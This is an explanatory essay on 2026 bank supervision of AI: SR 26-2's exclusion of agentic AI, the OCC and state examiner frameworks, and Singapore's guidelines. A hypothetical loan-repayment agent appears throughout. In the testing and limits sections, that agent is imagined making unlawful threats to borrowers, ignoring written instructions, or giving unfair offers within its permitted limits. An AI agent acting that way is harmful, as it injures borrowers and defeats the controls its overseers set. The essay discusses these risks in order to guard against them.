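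The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7 from 2011. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

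SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". SR 11-7 also required a quantitative output, though it allowed inputs based on expert judgment. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) notes that SR 26-2 added the word "complex" and the exclusions for simple arithmetic and for rule-based software that applies no such theory.

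Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their own risk management and governance practices to guide their choice of controls for these systems. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI model.

| System | Produces a quantitative estimate | Within SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard fitted to past loans | Yes | Yes |
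| Points chosen by staff and added up | A number, but from simple arithmetic | No |
| Language model that returns a default probability | Yes | No, because of footnote 3 |
| Language model that writes a credit memo | No | No |
| Agent that negotiates repayment | No | No |

When a language model returns probabilities of default, a validator can check them against actual defaults as easily as a scorecard's, but the footnote still excludes the model because of the technology it uses. A bank could therefore replace a validated scorecard with a language model that leads to the same lending decisions, and the guidance would no longer apply.

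The guidance is weak even for scorecards. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Protiviti notes that examiners could do so under the old guidance. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

### Arguments for and against waiting

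SR 11-7 suited statistical models that always give the same output for the same input. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed their careful use. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI in a July speech. Agents also change quickly, so a detailed test written in April might have been out of date by the autumn. The agencies wanted more information first, and the OCC's bulletin announced plans to ask for comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

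The main criticism comes from the same opinion piece, which supports dropping a framework that did not fit but objects that the agencies put nothing in its place. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents, and the bank has to guess which answer will satisfy them. The piece notes that SR 11-7 followed a financial crisis in which banks had trusted models that gave wrong results with high confidence and that few people had challenged.

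It also warns that agents can pass errors to one another. Suppose one agent summarises bank statements, a second writes the memo and a third sets the credit limit. If each introduces a serious error in 3% of cases, independently of the others, about 8.7% of cases will contain at least one (1 − 0.97³). SR 26-2 describes the risk from "interactions and dependencies among models", but footnote 3 excludes agents from that advice.

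In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. They wanted Congress to do the opposite of the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance during the year (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

A change in bank examinations has made the gap more serious. In August the OCC and the FDIC directed examiners to focus on material financial risks and limited how far back they can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The agencies wanted examiners to pay less attention to process and documentation (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). A bank that has never tested its repayment agent has only a process problem at first, and any losses may appear a year later. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators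 to scrap the limits on when examiners can criticize banks, because of the risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

Waiting seems reasonable for detailed test methods. It is harder to defend for basic steps, such as listing the agents in use or comparing decisions with outcomes, because those do not depend on how a model works. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools they can use now.

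### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners that covers much of what the April guidance left out. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies formerly called artificial intelligence, including their potential, and cites a recent executive order for the term. OCC staff prepared the text with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

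Examiners may use the OCC's framework to decide what to ask, but it is not binding. It sets no expectations for banks, which do not have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A sensible bank will still read it to learn what an examiner might want to see.

Morrison Foerster's law firm guide *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the sixteen components of the OCC's framework. The first is permitted use. Before deploying an agent, and again after any material change, a bank may write down what the agent is for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. The lender might let its repayment agent reduce payments for up to six months and waive up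 to $100 in fees. It might also forbid the agent to send an account to a collector and require it to hand over any borrower who mentions an illness to a person. Software outside the model should enforce the numerical limits, because a language model does not always follow written instructions.

The bank may then place each use in a risk tier. The factors include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, how much the system does on its own and how broad its permissions are. The OCC gives these factors more weight than technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

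That is sound for payments, but it could mislead a bank about credit memos. A memo is an internal draft and cannot take action, but if loan officers follow it in 95 cases out of 100, it determines the outcome of most applications. The bank should choose the tier based on how officers use the memo, which the decision-consequences factor would allow.

The framework distinguishes human approval before an action takes effect ("human-in-the-loop") from active monitoring by someone who can intervene ("human-on-the-loop"). As with the hiring agent, staff could not properly check every action, so the lender would probably require approval only for offers that are hard to reverse, and monitor the rest.

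The framework also cautiously extends model risk management to agents. Some existing principles "may be instructive", and a bank can adapt how often and how independently it applies them when a system changes quickly, gives varying answers or depends on a vendor's updates. A negotiation has no obvious equivalent to the comparison of 5% with 8%, so the lender would have to choose its own measure of success, such as the share of borrowers who complete a plan without falling behind on other debts.

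Testing should depend on how much is at stake, and monitoring may cover rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance. Showing that an event is rare takes many tests. If the repayment agent makes no unlawful threat in 300 test negotiations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean threatening four borrowers a day if it negotiates with 400. The lender would need about 30,000 negotiations without a threat to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

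The OCC groups testing with documentation, vendor management and internal audit under "assurance". The stated purpose of this group is to provide evidence that an agent's controls "continue to operate effectively". With such evidence, a bank could prove that its agent never waived more than $100 and still not know whether it had waived the right fees.

Banks that want more detail can use an industry framework with 230 control objectives, developed with more than 100 financial institutions. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lowenstein, explains that many of the controls call for specific evidence that should withstand an audit.

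### State examiners and Singapore

State regulators had published their own framework seven weeks before the OCC. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released it on 16 September for examiners of state-chartered banks and licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers. It also covers generative AI, which federal model risk guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

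Both frameworks rely on tiers and on the examiner's judgment, but they apply to different companies. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, but the OCC supervises the largest ones, which have national charters. Most state-chartered banks are far below $30 billion in assets, so the April guidance has little relevance to them even when they use an ordinary scorecard. The state framework is more relevant to a borrower whose lender is a licensed finance company.

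In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents as well as older models. An institution would rate each use of AI by its impact, the AI's complexity and how much the institution relies on it. A credit memo that officers nearly always follow would rate high on reliance. Unlike the OCC's approach, the proposal counts complexity, which makes sense because a complex system is harder to test even when its task is modest.

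Another Singaporean agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends restricting an agent's tools and permissions, deciding in advance where a person must approve its actions, and testing the agent's whole workflow as well as its final answers. A workflow test for the repayment agent would check whether the agent looked up the right account before making an offer.

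### What limits on an agent leave unproved

Restricting an AI agent to permitted uses limits a bank's losses from the first day, whereas validation has to wait for outcomes to study. If software caps waived fees at $100 for each of 5,000 borrowers, the bank can lose at most $500,000 in fees, however badly the agent behaves. Validation also offers little protection against misuse. According to the April guidance, a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if someone misapplies it.

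Within those limits, the agent can still be inaccurate or unfair. It might give six months of reduced payments to people who would have caught up in one, and one month to people who needed six. It might offer the six-month plan to 40% of borrowers in group A but only 28% of those in group B with similar debts and incomes, a ratio of 0.70. Each of these offers is permitted, and a supervisor reviewing them one at a time could reasonably have approved them all. The lender would find the problem only by comparing outcomes and groups. A tier can indicate how urgently the lender should make those comparisons, but it doesn't show whether the agent's offers are accurate or fair.

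A bank could do part of ordinary validation on these systems by having them record predictions. The memo tool could state a probability of default before the officer decides, and the repayment agent could state the chance that a borrower will keep to a plan. If the agent gave an 80% chance for each of 500 plans and only 350 borrowers (70%) kept to them, the lender would know that the agent was too optimistic, just as it knew that the scorecard's 5% was too low. Regulators could ask for such predictions now, because checking them does not depend on how the model works. But as with the ratings in bias tests, the recorded number might have little to do with the memo's text or the agent's offer, so the lender would have to test those too.
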